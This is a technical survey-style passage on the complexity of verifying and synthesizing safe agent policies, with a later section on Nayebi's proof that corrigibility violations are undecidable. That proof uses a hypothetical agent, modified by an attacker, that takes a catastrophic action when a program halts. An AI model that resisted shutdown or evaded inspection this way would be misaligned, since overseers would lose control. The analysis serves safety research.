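Stewart wrote that PSPACE-complete problems are "out of the reach" of the heuristic programs that handle many NP-complete ones. The Connect Four results show that this was too pessimistic as a general claim. They don't show how often synthesis succeeds overall, because the people who submit formulas to a competition choose how large the formulas are.

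### Stewart's proof with three states and two actions

Stewart proved the theorem again without formulas. He starts from alternating Turing machines, which are nondeterministic machines with two types of state. The machine accepts from an existential state if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and from a universal state only if all of them do. The problems that such machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. *Word problems and embedding-obstructions in cellular automata groups on groups* (2025) uses the same equality in a quite different part of mathematics.

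An alternating machine is already a game, so little translation remains. Stewart first pads the machine with dummy states until it has at most two next steps at any point, existential and universal states take turns, and every path ends in acceptance or rejection. Then he builds the environment:

- The agent has two actions, "left" and "right", with which it chooses the next step at existential states.
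- Two environment states, also standing for left and right, record the adversary's choice at universal states.
- A third environment state is bad and marks a path on which the machine rejects.
- The rule τ reads the history as a list of directions, replays the machine along them and works out what can come next.

The horizon equals the machine's running time, up to a constant factor. A safe policy picks a direction at every existential state so that all remaining paths end in acceptance. Such a policy exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

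The formula reduction also needs only three states and two actions when the start state is 0. Another advantage of Stewart's method is that changing the type of machine changes the problem's complexity class. If the machine has no universal states, it is an ordinary nondeterministic machine and the problem is in NP. The problem is in coNP if the machine has no existential states, and in P if each step has only one possible next step.

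Stewart also repaired the definition on which the original theorem rests. Wooldridge had tried to restrict the problem to environments whose runs have length polynomial in the number of actions times the number of states. This condition excludes nothing when applied to a single environment, because "polynomial" only restricts how lengths grow over a whole family of inputs. For example, an environment with three states and two actions has a product of 6, and a run of a million steps is still shorter than 6⁸, which is 1,679,616. Stewart instead adds the horizon b to the input and cuts every run off after b actions. He reports that the original proofs essentially still work with this change.

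A second gap in the original proof was that it didn't explain how the reduction writes τ, which the input contains as a program. Stewart constructs one fixed program that can simulate any alternating machine on any input along any list of directions. The reduction then only has to insert the description of a particular machine and its input.

Laurence and colleagues set the horizon to the number of states times the number of actions, so every run with three states and two actions ends after six actions. Minimax is fast in this case because there are at most 6⁶ = 46,656 full-length histories. Encoding a long game in this format requires more states, even if they serve only to lengthen the runs. Stewart's result about three states and two actions therefore requires a horizon that can grow without adding states or actions.

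### When one side has no real choice

Stewart's classification covers every combination of numbers of states and actions, for runs of at most b actions:

| States | Actions | Deciding whether a safe policy exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | coNP-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete |
| 1 | any number | trivial |

"P-complete" means the problem is among the hardest in P, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm, but probably not one that runs much faster on many processors.

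If the agent's only action is to wait, the question of whether a safe policy exists has no "there is" steps and becomes the verification problem for the policy "always wait".

With two states, the adversary has no real choice, since it takes the bad state whenever τ permits it. The agent therefore needs a list of at most b actions after which τ never permits the bad state. Such a list is a short proof that a safe policy exists and can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-hard because the agent's actions can encode an assignment to a formula's variables, and τ can permit only the bad state after the last action if the assignment makes the formula false. Finding a safe policy then means finding a satisfying assignment.

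The same holds for larger environments in which τ always returns a single state. Laurence and colleagues list synthesis in these deterministic environments as NP-complete when the rule may depend on the history. For example, a robot alone in a warehouse can follow a fixed plan if every machine behaves exactly as the model predicts, because the robot doesn't need to react to anything.

The class also drops to NP if the environment helps the agent, as in Stewart's "optimistic" problems, where the agent only has to make success possible on one run. The agent's and the environment's choices are then all quantified by "there is", so one successful run is a short proof. The jump to PSPACE comes from alternating between the agent's choices and those of an adversary trying to make it fail.

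The table shows that designers can rarely make the problem easier by reducing the number of states and actions. A controller with two buttons and a sensor with three readings can still pose a PSPACE-complete problem, as long as what happens next may depend on the whole history through an arbitrary fast program. Stewart concludes that making the problem easier requires other restrictions, most obviously on the rule τ.

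Work on logics for multi-agent systems supports this. Coalition Logic is a formal language for statements about what a group of agents can force in one step. Statements can be nested, so a long formula can describe a game of many steps. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026), checking such a formula takes polynomial time if the input lists every state and transition, and is PSPACE-complete if the input is a compact program. With the full list, an algorithm can work out once for each state what the group can force from there, however many histories lead to that state. With a compact program, the number of states may be exponential in the program's length.

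### Existence, the next action and the whole policy

People use "synthesis" for different tasks. The theorem is about deciding whether a safe policy exists. An agent in operation needs an action that keeps it safe now, while an engineer may want the complete policy written out before the agent is switched on.

A procedure for deciding whether a safe policy exists also lets an agent choose its next action. Given the history so far, the agent checks for each possible action whether a safe policy would exist for the rest of the run after it, whatever the adversary replies. It takes the first action that passes, which requires at most |A| checks when there are |A| actions. If a safe policy exists at the start, an agent that does this at every step stays safe, because each action it takes leaves it a safe continuation after every reply.

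Finding a safe next action can be hard even when a safe policy is known to exist. Take any quantified formula F and let the agent's first action decide which side it plays. If it picks 0, it plays the ∃ variables and is safe if the inner formula comes out true. If it picks 1, it plays the ∀ variables and is safe if the inner formula comes out false. One of the two sides always has a winning strategy, so a safe policy exists for every F. But 0 is a safe first action only if F is true, and 1 is safe only if F is false. A program that finds the safe first action therefore determines whether F is true, which makes the task PSPACE-hard.

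If a safe policy exists, running minimax at every step is one. Its program is short, containing only the search procedure and the description of the environment, and it needs only polynomial memory. The first decision takes most of the time because, with two actions and two replies per step, each later search covers a quarter as many plays as the one before. All the later searches together add at most about a third to the time of the first.

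Writing the whole policy down as a table is a different matter, because the output can be exponentially long. If the adversary supplies 8 bits at each of 20 steps, the agent may face 256ᵗ different histories after t replies. Its table needs an entry for each of

1 + 256 + 256² + … + 256¹⁹ = (2¹⁶⁰ − 1)/255

histories, or about 5.7 × 10⁴⁵. If each entry took up one silicon atom, the table would weigh about as much as the asteroid Vesta. During a single run the agent uses only 20 of the entries.

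A policy with a long table can have a short program. If the agent's task is to repeat the adversary's latest move, the table has 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ entries, but the program is one line. Most policies can't be shortened this way. With two actions and N histories, there are 2ᴺ possible policies but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than its N-bit table. But synthesis requires only one safe policy, and if one exists, a short minimax program can always compute one.

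But minimax is slow, and an agent that has to act within a second can't use it for long games. Such an agent needs a program that is both short and fast, which may not exist. If the adversary in the game about F first dictates the formula and the agent then chooses its side, a safe policy has to decide every quantified formula of that length.

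## When the policy must be small or memoryless

The PSPACE theorem applies when the agent's policy can be any function from histories to actions, including functions too large to store. A trained neural network is much more limited, because its designers fix the architecture and training only chooses the weights. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(112 billion) policies, one for each setting of the weights. Its developer needs to know whether any of these policies is safe, and they may all be unsafe even if a safe policy exists outside this set.

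### Choosing the weights before the game begins

In the size-bounded version of synthesis, the input is an environment, a set of bad states and a number z, and the question is whether some circuit with at most z gates is a safe policy. Another version replaces z with a neural network whose weights are unspecified, and the question is whether some choice of weights makes the network a safe policy. In both versions, the question is whether there is a policy such that, for every list of adversary moves, the run contains no bad state. The descriptions of the policy and the list of moves have polynomial length, and replaying the run takes polynomial time, so the problem is in Σ2P.

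The agent still reacts to the adversary, because the network's output depends on the history. But the weights determine every reaction, and they are fixed before the adversary's first move. The replay therefore only has to compute the agent's replies, whereas in the unrestricted problem each reply is a separate choice.

Like the horizon, z counts towards the input size at its numerical value, since nobody could write down a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates.

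The problem is also Σ2P-hard. The reduction uses a formula over two groups of variables, X and Y. The agent announces all its X values before the adversary announces any Y values, and the run is safe if the formula is true. A policy in this environment is a list of bits, which a circuit of polynomial size can store. With z set to that size, a safe circuit exists exactly when some values of X make the formula true for all values of Y.

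Safe weights are short to write down, but they can't be checked quickly, because verifying that they are safe is coNP-complete. Proving that no safe weights exist is harder still, because every possible setting of the weights may need its own failing run. Listing all these runs is feasible only when there are few settings. For example, if an engineer can adjust only one threshold with 1,000 possible values, then 1,000 failing runs, one for each value, prove that no value is safe. Deciding whether safe weights exist is in coNP whenever the number of free bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

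### Agents that see only the current state

A memoryless policy is small if the environment has few states, because it can be stored as a table with one action per state. With 100 states and four actions, the table fits in 200 bits. Laurence and colleagues proved that deciding whether a successful memoryless policy exists is Σ2P-complete when the environment's rule may depend on the whole history. The problem is in Σ2P for the same reason as before, with the table in place of the weights.

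Their hardness proof starts from a formula over x1 to xn and y1 to yn and asks whether some values of the x's make it true for all values of the y's. In the safety version, the environment works as follows:

- In state xi, the agent plays "true" or "false".
- The adversary then picks one of two states, "yi true" or "yi false".
- From either of these, the action "next" leads to the state for the agent's next variable.
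- After the adversary's last choice, the action "evaluate" leads to a good final state if the recorded values make the formula true, and to the bad state otherwise.
- Any other action leads to the bad state.

The construction uses 3n + 2 states and four actions. The players alternate as they do in the PSPACE game, but the agent reaches the same state x2 whether y1 is true or false, so a memoryless agent must play the same bit in both cases. Its policy therefore fixes one value for each x, and the policy is safe exactly when those values make the formula true whatever the adversary does.

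An agent with memory could let x2 depend on y1, so the question in the same environment would be whether ∃x1 ∀y1 ∃x2 ∀y2 … holds, which is the PSPACE-complete problem. Without memory, no x can depend on any y, so all the ∃ quantifiers move to the front.

In the two-round game, x2 has to equal y1. In the environment of Laurence and colleagues, a memoryless agent has to choose x2 without seeing y1, so no memoryless policy is safe, although the policy that plays 1 and then copies y1 is safe.

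In the four-state version of the game, however, the agent can copy the adversary's latest bit without memory, because states 0 and 1 record that bit. The agent plays 1 at the start, 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Whether an agent loses anything by being memoryless therefore depends on what information the modeller includes in the states.

In an explicit environment, a memoryless policy can guarantee safety for as long as any policy with memory can. For each state, one can compute how many further steps the agent can guarantee to stay safe. If the agent always takes the action with the longest guarantee, each move shortens that guarantee by at most one step, and the choice of action depends only on the current state.

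Laurence and colleagues show that, in deterministic environments with a history-dependent rule, deciding whether a safe policy exists remains NP-complete when the policy must be memoryless. However, a safe policy may exist only if memory is allowed. For example, a robot that must turn left the first time it reaches a junction and right the second time has a safe policy but no safe memoryless one.

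### Short windows and timers

One compromise lets the agent see the last k states and the actions between them. In the two-round game, a window of two states is enough, because the agent can still see the adversary's choice of y1 when it reaches x2.

Laurence and colleagues prove that the problem remains Σ2P-complete for every fixed window length k. They reduce the memoryless problem to this one by replacing each state with a row of k copies, which the agent walks through using a dummy action. The agent makes its real decision at the last copy, when its window contains only copies of the same state, so it knows no more than a memoryless agent. Conversely, the problem with window length k reduces to the memoryless one by treating every possible window as a single state in a new environment.

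The table has about |E|ᵏ|A|ᵏ⁻¹ entries. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 16,000 entries for k = 3 and about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ for k = 10. If the window covers the whole run, the agent has full memory and the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

An "oblivious" agent sees only the number of actions it has taken, like a traffic light on a timer. Designing one is also Σ2P-complete, and the proof uses the same environment. The agent's odd-numbered actions set the x's and its even-numbered actions are forced, so a list of actions can do everything a memoryless table can.

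This result needs a stated limit on the number of actions. Without one, deciding whether an oblivious agent can reach one state while avoiding another is PSPACE-hard even in an explicit environment, according to a theorem that Laurence and colleagues state without proof.

History can also help the agent work out which environment it is in. Suppose the agent knows that it faces one of several listed environments, but not which. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) reports that maximizing expected reward over a finite horizon is then PSPACE-complete for policies that use the whole history. It cites a result that the problem is NP-hard for policies that use only the current state and the time.

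### Memoryless policies with exponentially long tables

Memoryless policies are small only if there are few states. When a circuit over n variables describes the environment, there are 2ⁿ states, and a memoryless policy may have to specify an action for each. If the agent sees all the variables, the longest-guarantee rule still works, so a safe memoryless policy exists whenever any safe policy does. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, as it is when policies can use memory.

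Finding a safe policy can become harder if the agent sees only some of the variables. Suppose the adversary sets 100 bits and the agent sees 40 of them. A memoryless agent must act the same way in all states that look alike to it, so its table has 2⁴⁰ entries, about 10¹², and each entry covers 2⁶⁰ states. Minimax can no longer discard each branch after exploring it, because an action chosen in one branch also fixes the agent's action in states that look the same in other branches.

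The obvious method is to guess the whole table and check it against every run. This puts the problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs of exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger.

He and colleagues study this setting for logics that describe what groups of agents can achieve with memoryless strategies and partial observation. For the logic ATL, which allows these statements to be nested, they prove that checking a formula against a succinct system is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete. This is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a solver for NEXP problems. When the input lists every state, a solver for NP problems is enough.

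Their theorem corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su that claimed NEXP-completeness. He et al. found errors in both halves of the earlier proof. The hardness half used a formula about a single step, for which the problem is only PSPACE-complete. The membership half used an exponential-time computation that alternates many times between "there is" and "for every", and such a computation isn't enough to show that a problem is in NEXP.

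Removing an agent's memory can therefore make the design problem harder. The problem is in Σ2P whenever the policy's size is polynomially bounded, even with partial observation, because the replay can give the network only the variables it observes.

### Training a robust classifier

A similar problem arises in machine learning, where a defender chooses a network's parameters and an attacker then makes one small change to an input. A classifier is robust on an input if no such change alters its output. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that finding a change that fools a given network is NP-complete. Deciding whether a network has parameters that make it robust is Σ2P-complete, even for one input.

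The reduction takes a formula over X and Y and encodes X in the network's free parameters and Y in its inputs. The reference input is ½ in every coordinate. The attacker may change each coordinate to any value between 0 and 1, and values above ½ count as true. The network outputs 0 on the reference input and the formula's truth value everywhere else. The network is robust exactly when its parameters make the formula false for every Y.

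The theorem holds when the parameters must be valid and the network must be robust, which is the condition used in the proof. The printed statement requires only that the network be robust if the parameters are valid, so any invalid parameters would satisfy it.

The proof needs the validity test because it forces every free parameter to be 0 or 1. If all the weights of an ordinary network were free, training could set the last layer's weights to zero, making the output constant and therefore robust, but useless. In practice, the need for accuracy on other data rules out a constant output, but the theorem makes no assumption about accuracy. Similarly, an agent can satisfy a safety requirement trivially if its environment lets it stay safe by doing nothing.

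Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ2P helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. The gap is consistent with these repeated failures but can't establish their cause, because it concerns worst-case networks. They also note that attackers have other advantages, such as being able to focus on one input at a time.

They also describe a defence that reverses the gap. It searches around each incoming input and rejects the input if it finds a nearby one with a different label. Running an exact version is NP-hard, but fooling it with changes larger than the radius it protects is Σ2P-hard. The defender moves computation from training to use, as an agent does when it searches for its next action instead of following a stored policy.

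When the policy's size is bounded, a longer interaction doesn't raise the complexity class. The problem is already Σ2P-hard with one exchange, and it is still in Σ2P with polynomially many steps.

### Real-valued weights and random choices

The Σ2P upper bound assumes that weights are short strings of bits, as they are on a computer. Theorists who treat weights as exact real numbers use other classes, such as ∃ℝ, which contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lets an adversary choose the network's parameters from an uncertainty set and concludes that verification is then outside the polynomial hierarchy.

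Real numbers also appear when policies may randomize. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that chooses an environment's transition probabilities within known limits. It measures a policy by its regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for the probabilities the adversary chose.

Deciding whether a deterministic memoryless policy can keep the regret below a threshold is Σ2P-complete when the process has no cycles and the adversary's choices for different states and actions are independent. The problem is in Σ2P because it comes down to whether there is a table of actions that keeps the regret below the threshold for every rival policy and every combination of extreme values of the probabilities. The hardness proof doesn't carry over to randomized policies, which can achieve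 lower regret by mixing actions.

For safety, it is enough to search among deterministic policies. A randomized policy is safe only if every action it might take is safe, so fixing each random choice to any one of its possible outcomes gives a deterministic policy that is also safe.

Engelen and colleagues recover some of the benefit of memory with a portfolio, a small set of memoryless policies from which the agent selects as it learns how its environment behaves. In a simulated data centre with 330 states, the estimated worst-case regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. These figures assume the agent always uses the best policy in the set. After 10,000 iterations with ten policies, their selection method had identified the best one in only about half the runs, but the policies it recommended were nearly as good.

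### Environments with no small safe policy

If no network of a given size is safe, a larger one might be. But no polynomial bound on size is enough for every environment that has a safe policy, unless PSPACE equals Σ2P. With such a bound, one could solve the general synthesis problem by guessing a policy within the bound and testing it against every list of adversary moves, which would put a PSPACE-complete problem in Σ2P.

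Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, sets out this type of argument for environments governed by chance. He also constructs an environment in which the best policy is hard to compress. Random draws first spell out a 3-SAT formula over n variables, and the agent bets on whether it is satisfiable. The environment then draws a random assignment and pays out:

| Bet | Assignment satisfies the formula | Assignment doesn't satisfy it |
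|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1 |
| Unsatisfiable | 2 | 2 |

If the formula is unsatisfiable, betting "satisfiable" earns 1 and betting "unsatisfiable" earns 2. If at least one of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfies it, the expected payoff from betting "satisfiable" is at least 3 − 1/2ⁿ. The best policy therefore bets "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The environment's description depends only on n, so a small circuit for the policy would also be a small circuit for 3-SAT. If such circuits existed for every n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

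Liberatore cites a 2002 proof by Allender and colleagues that even approximately optimal policies can require more than polynomial size, unless every problem in PSPACE has small circuits.

All of these results are conditional. An unconditional proof that some safe policies can't be small would be a major breakthrough, because it would also prove that P and PSPACE differ. Liberatore proves that if P equals PSPACE, every such environment has an optimal history-dependent policy of polynomial size. The same is true of safe policies, because each next action could then be computed in polynomial time, and therefore by a small circuit.

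A small policy here is one that a small circuit can compute, which limits computing time as well as storage. Minimax, for example, has a short program but an exponentially large circuit. A network that runs once per action is a circuit about the size of the network. If it runs 1,000 times before acting, for example to write out intermediate reasoning, the circuit is about 1,000 times larger and may compute policies that a single pass cannot.

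A size bound helps less when outcomes are random instead of chosen by an adversary, because computing an expected reward means adding up exponentially many runs, while one bad run is enough to refute safety. Liberatore shows that deciding whether a policy of bounded size reaches a given expected reward is NPᴾᴾ-complete. PP is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether at least half of a formula's assignments satisfy it, and NPᴾᴾ contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

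### Which class applies to a learned agent

For a learned agent in a succinct environment with a polynomial horizon, the class depends on what the developer can still change:

| Question | Class |
|---|---|
| Is this trained network safe? | coNP-complete |
| Can any setting of the weights make this architecture safe? | Σ2P-complete |
| Does any safe policy exist, whatever its size? | PSPACE-complete |

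The first two entries assume that the architecture can represent any formula with a network not much larger than the formula itself. The problems may be easier for a particular family of networks.

A developer who finds a failing run, retrains the network and checks it again is trying to solve the Σ2P problem, even though each check is a coNP problem. If no setting of the weights is safe, retraining can't succeed, but a larger network or a search at run time might. If no safe policy exists at all, the developer has to change the environment, perhaps by removing some of the adversary's options or giving the agent a safe way to stop.

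## How the horizon, the description and chance change the class

The coNP and PSPACE results assume that the environment is described succinctly, that runs have polynomial length, and that an adversary makes every open choice. Changing any one of these assumptions can move either problem into a different class. Some restrictions on the adversary make the synthesis problem harder even though they make the agent's task easier.

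### Environments small enough to list

Suppose the input lists every state and transition, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the policy is a table with one action per state. Verification then amounts to checking whether a bad state is reachable, which is complete for NL, the class of problems that a program can solve by guessing while it stores only a fixed number of pointers into the input. To show that a policy is unsafe, the program guesses a path to a bad state one step at a time and stores only the current state and the number of steps taken. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved that a problem in NL stays in NL when its yes and no answers are swapped, so confirming safety is no harder.

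Synthesis is also NL-complete if the environment is deterministic, because the agent only needs a path that avoids the bad states. With an adversary, it is P-complete. It is in P because an algorithm can work backwards from the bad states, marking each state where every action lets the adversary move to a marked one. It is P-hard because any Boolean circuit with "not" gates only at the inputs can be turned into a game. Play moves from the output to the inputs, and the agent chooses the next wire at each "or" gate while the adversary chooses at each "and" gate. The agent can force play to end at an input with value 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

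The horizon does not change the class in an explicit environment. Each round of backward marking either adds a state or ends the process, so an environment with 100 states needs at most 100 rounds. An agent that can guarantee its safety there for 100 steps can guarantee it forever.

### Runs of exponential length

Stewart argues that safety tasks need longer runs than other tasks. A web crawler, for example, should never gain access to data it has no clearance for. He therefore also studies runs of up to 2ᵇ actions, where b still adds its numerical value to the input size.

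When a circuit over n Boolean variables describes the environment and the policy is also a circuit, possibly with its own memory bits, a failing run may be far too long to serve as a short proof. For example, the environment might be a 60-bit counter that goes up by one at every step, with a bad state when every bit is 1. A computer that simulated a billion steps per second would need about 36 years to reach that state.

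Verification in this setting is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because the checker can guess the adversary's moves one at a time, storing only the current variables, the policy's memory and a step counter. For the lower bound, *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) uses a system with a single agent and no adversary. The circuit computes one step of a machine with n memory cells, and the question is whether the machine ever accepts. If accepting counts as the bad state, a policy that only waits is safe exactly when the machine never accepts. Over a polynomial horizon, replaying the run once would settle such a case quickly, but here the replay may take exponentially many steps.

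Synthesis becomes EXPTIME-complete (EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time). An algorithm can list all the states, of which there are at most exponentially many, and solve the resulting explicit game. The hardness proof again uses alternating machines, but limits them to polynomial memory instead of limiting their running time. Such machines solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. The circuit updates the machine's memory, while the agent and the adversary choose its steps as in Stewart's proof.

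P and EXPTIME are provably different, so synthesis over exponentially long runs has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Verification might still have one, because P might equal PSPACE.

Research on planning, where an agent has to reach a goal, gives the same classes. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) credits Tom Bylander with a 1994 proof that planning with deterministic actions is PSPACE-complete when the description is compact. When actions can have several possible outcomes, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, a result that *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) attributes to Michael Littman. The planner can guess its actions one at a time and forget them unless it faces an adversary, in which case it has to be ready for every reply.

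Stewart's environments are harder still, because their rule can depend on the whole history. For runs of up to 2ᵇ actions, he proves that synthesis is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. (He writes NEXPSPACE, which is the same class by Savitch's theorem.) With three states and one action, there is only one policy, so synthesis amounts to checking it, and the problem is coNEXPTIME-complete. When the answer is no, there is a proof of exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

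The two kinds of environment differ in how many situations an algorithm has to consider. A circuit with 10 variables has 1,024 states, and an algorithm can merge any two histories that lead to the same state at the same step, because the agent's prospects are the same after both. In Stewart's setting, if b is 10, a run lasts up to 1,024 steps. With two possible replies at each step, the adversary has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sequences of replies, about 10³⁰⁸, and no algorithm can merge them in general because the rule may treat each one differently.

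The polynomial-horizon proofs then apply with every polynomial length replaced by an exponential one. A failing run is exponentially long, which turns coNP into coNEXPTIME, and minimax stores an exponentially long history, which turns PSPACE into EXPSPACE. Stewart notes that runs of length 2^(2ᵇ) and beyond raise the classes in the same way.

### Runs without a limit

Removing the horizon changes neither class for a circuit over n variables. The environment has only 2ⁿ states, so any danger that can arise can do so within a bounded number of steps. This bound does not hold for a rule that reads the history, because the history can record more data as it grows.

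Stewart points to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. For a given program P, the agent has one action, "wait". After t actions, the rule simulates P for t steps and permits only the bad state if P has halted by then, and only a good state otherwise. Waiting is safe forever if and only if P never halts. Any method that solved verification or synthesis for unlimited runs would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

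Without a horizon, verification and synthesis are both undecidable, and they no longer differ in difficulty in the sense that both are co-RE-complete. For either problem, a program can confirm every no-answer, but no program can confirm every yes-answer. If a policy is unsafe, a program that tries all runs of length 1, then 2, and so on will eventually find a failing one. If no safe policy exists, a program that applies minimax to longer and longer horizons will eventually reach one at which the agent loses, because the agent and the adversary have only finitely many options at each step, so an agent that can survive every finite horizon also has a policy that survives forever.

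Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the halting argument to corrigibility, the property that an agent accepts shutdown and correction and doesn't interfere with either. Nayebi considers an inspector who receives an agent that an attacker may have modified in any way, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility (Proposition 4). For any program P, the proof constructs an agent that takes a single catastrophic action if P halts and otherwise does nothing, and pairs it with a dummy environment. The proof thus puts the halting problem in the agent, whereas Stewart's suggestion puts it in the environment.

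More powerful inspectors don't remove the obstacle. Nayebi considers oracles, imaginary devices that instantly answer some undecidable questions, and proves that the problem is undecidable again for agents that can consult the same oracle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an oracle for the halting problem raises the limit of computation by exactly one level. Nayebi's corollary seems to misplace the unsafe agents in this hierarchy of levels. It puts them in a class of "for every" statements, but a single failing run is enough to prove an agent unsafe, so unsafe agents belong in the matching "there is" class and safe agents in the "for every" class.

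A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so in principle exhaustive search can decide whether it is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that this holds for any one finite system, but shows that deciding whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations is co-RE-complete, and therefore undecidable.

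Nayebi suggests limiting the inspection to a polynomial number of steps. His Proposition 5 states that a randomized algorithm can then decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. As stated, this conflicts with the coNP-hardness of verification. If the environment draws n random bits and the agent misbehaves when they satisfy a 3-SAT formula, the probability of a violation is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT, which very few theorists expect a fast randomized algorithm to do. Random runs can provide evidence that a risk is below some tolerance, but they will almost always miss a single bad case among 2ⁿ.

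### Known probabilities in place of an adversary

Suppose the environment's choices are random, with probabilities given in the input, and the agent must keep the probability of reaching a bad state at or below a threshold p. If p is zero and the horizon is finite, the problem is the same as if an adversary chose among the outcomes with positive probability, because the agent must avoid bad states whichever outcome occurs.

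With a positive threshold, verification over a polynomial horizon becomes PP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013). PP contains both NP and coNP. As with a limit on Yao's alignment error, one failing run no longer refutes the policy, so the checker has to count failing runs. Suppose an environment draws 20 random bits and moves to the bad state if they satisfy a formula. With a threshold of one in a thousand, waiting is acceptable if at most 1,048 of the 1,048,576 assignments satisfy the formula.

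When the environment replies at random rather than as an adversary, synthesis remains PSPACE-complete over a polynomial horizon. The search still goes through the possible runs one at a time, but it averages over the environment's replies instead of taking the worst one, as minimax does. These averages need only polynomially many bits. If plans may run for exponentially many steps, synthesis is EXPTIME-complete, as it is against an adversary.

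*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* finds that, for plans of limited size, if evaluating a plan is complete for a class C, then deciding whether a good plan exists is typically complete for NPᶜ, the class of problems that an NP machine can solve with the help of a solver for C. For plans without loops, C is PP, which gives the class NPᴾᴾ that Liberatore found for small policies. Plans with loops can run for exponentially long, and finding a good small one is PSPACE-complete. The adversarial problem also fits this pattern. Checking a policy is coNP-complete, and an NP machine with a solver for coNP problems can solve exactly the problems in Σ2P.

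In an explicit environment, however, limiting the plan makes the problem harder. Finding the best unrestricted policy takes polynomial time, but finding a good fixed sequence of actions is NP-complete, because the same sequence has to work for every state the agent might be in instead of using an action chosen separately for each state.

### Adversaries that choose the probabilities

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data and know them only to within some range. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary sees the agent's action and then picks the transition probabilities from a specified set. Researchers often assume that these sets are "rectangular", which means the adversary can choose separately for each state and action.

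Suppose a machine breaks each day with a probability between 1 and 3 percent, finishes its job with a probability between 10 and 20 percent, and otherwise carries on. The adversary maximizes the chance that the machine breaks before finishing by choosing 3 and 10 percent. The machine then runs for 1/0.13 ≈ 7.7 days on average, and the chance that it breaks before finishing is 0.03/0.13, or about 23 percent.

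*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for computing the worst-case probability that a fixed memoryless policy stays safe in larger explicit processes. The method treats probability as a fluid, with one unit entering at the start. For each state, x is the expected number of visits and f is the expected number of moves along each outgoing transition. The adversary's probabilities are the ratios f/x, which must satisfy the limits on its choices. Multiplying these limits by x turns them into linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the adversary's best choice.

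Asadi and colleagues also show that both sides have optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless. This places synthesis in both NP and coNP, because a good agent policy is a short proof that the agent can reach a required level of safety, and a good adversary policy is a short proof that the agent can't.

The difficulty also depends on what the policy has to achieve. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (November 2026) requires a policy's expected reward to stay within a set limit of the best policy's under the same probabilities. Its reduction from Max-Cut shows that checking this is coNP-hard, even when the policy has one action per state and the rewards are known exactly. By contrast, robust dynamic programming, a standard method, can check a fixed requirement, such as a minimum expected reward.

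With a fixed requirement, the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. But the loss is the difference between two values that depend on the same probabilities, so a choice that hurts the policy may also hurt the best alternative. The largest loss can also lie in the interior of the permitted set, where testing only the corners would miss it. In a three-state example from the same paper, the largest loss at any corner is about 1.43, but some interior probabilities give about 1.63.

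A checker can avoid the hard problem by computing an upper bound on the loss. If the bound is within the limit, the policy passes, though some acceptable policies will fail. The paper applies such bounds to blood-pressure treatment under uncertain forecasts. With a permitted loss of 0.03 years of life in full health, the bounds certify a choice of treatments for 93.6 percent of about 32 million adults who have more than one admissible option.

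### Adversaries with little memory

*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) studies an adversary that must follow a program with at most k memory states. In the paper's example, a robot has to spend two steps in a row at a charging station without colliding with a human in the same workspace. A human with four memory states can always block the robot. With three states, the human can block only two of the three stations, so a robot that watches long enough can find the free one.

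An agent can ignore an unrestricted adversary's past behaviour because it doesn't predict future behaviour. If the adversary has limited memory, the agent can gain by experimenting, but an experiment may leave the agent in a position it can't recover from. Raju and colleagues prove that synthesis is PSPACE-hard in this case, even though the game is explicit and would take polynomial time to solve against an unrestricted adversary.

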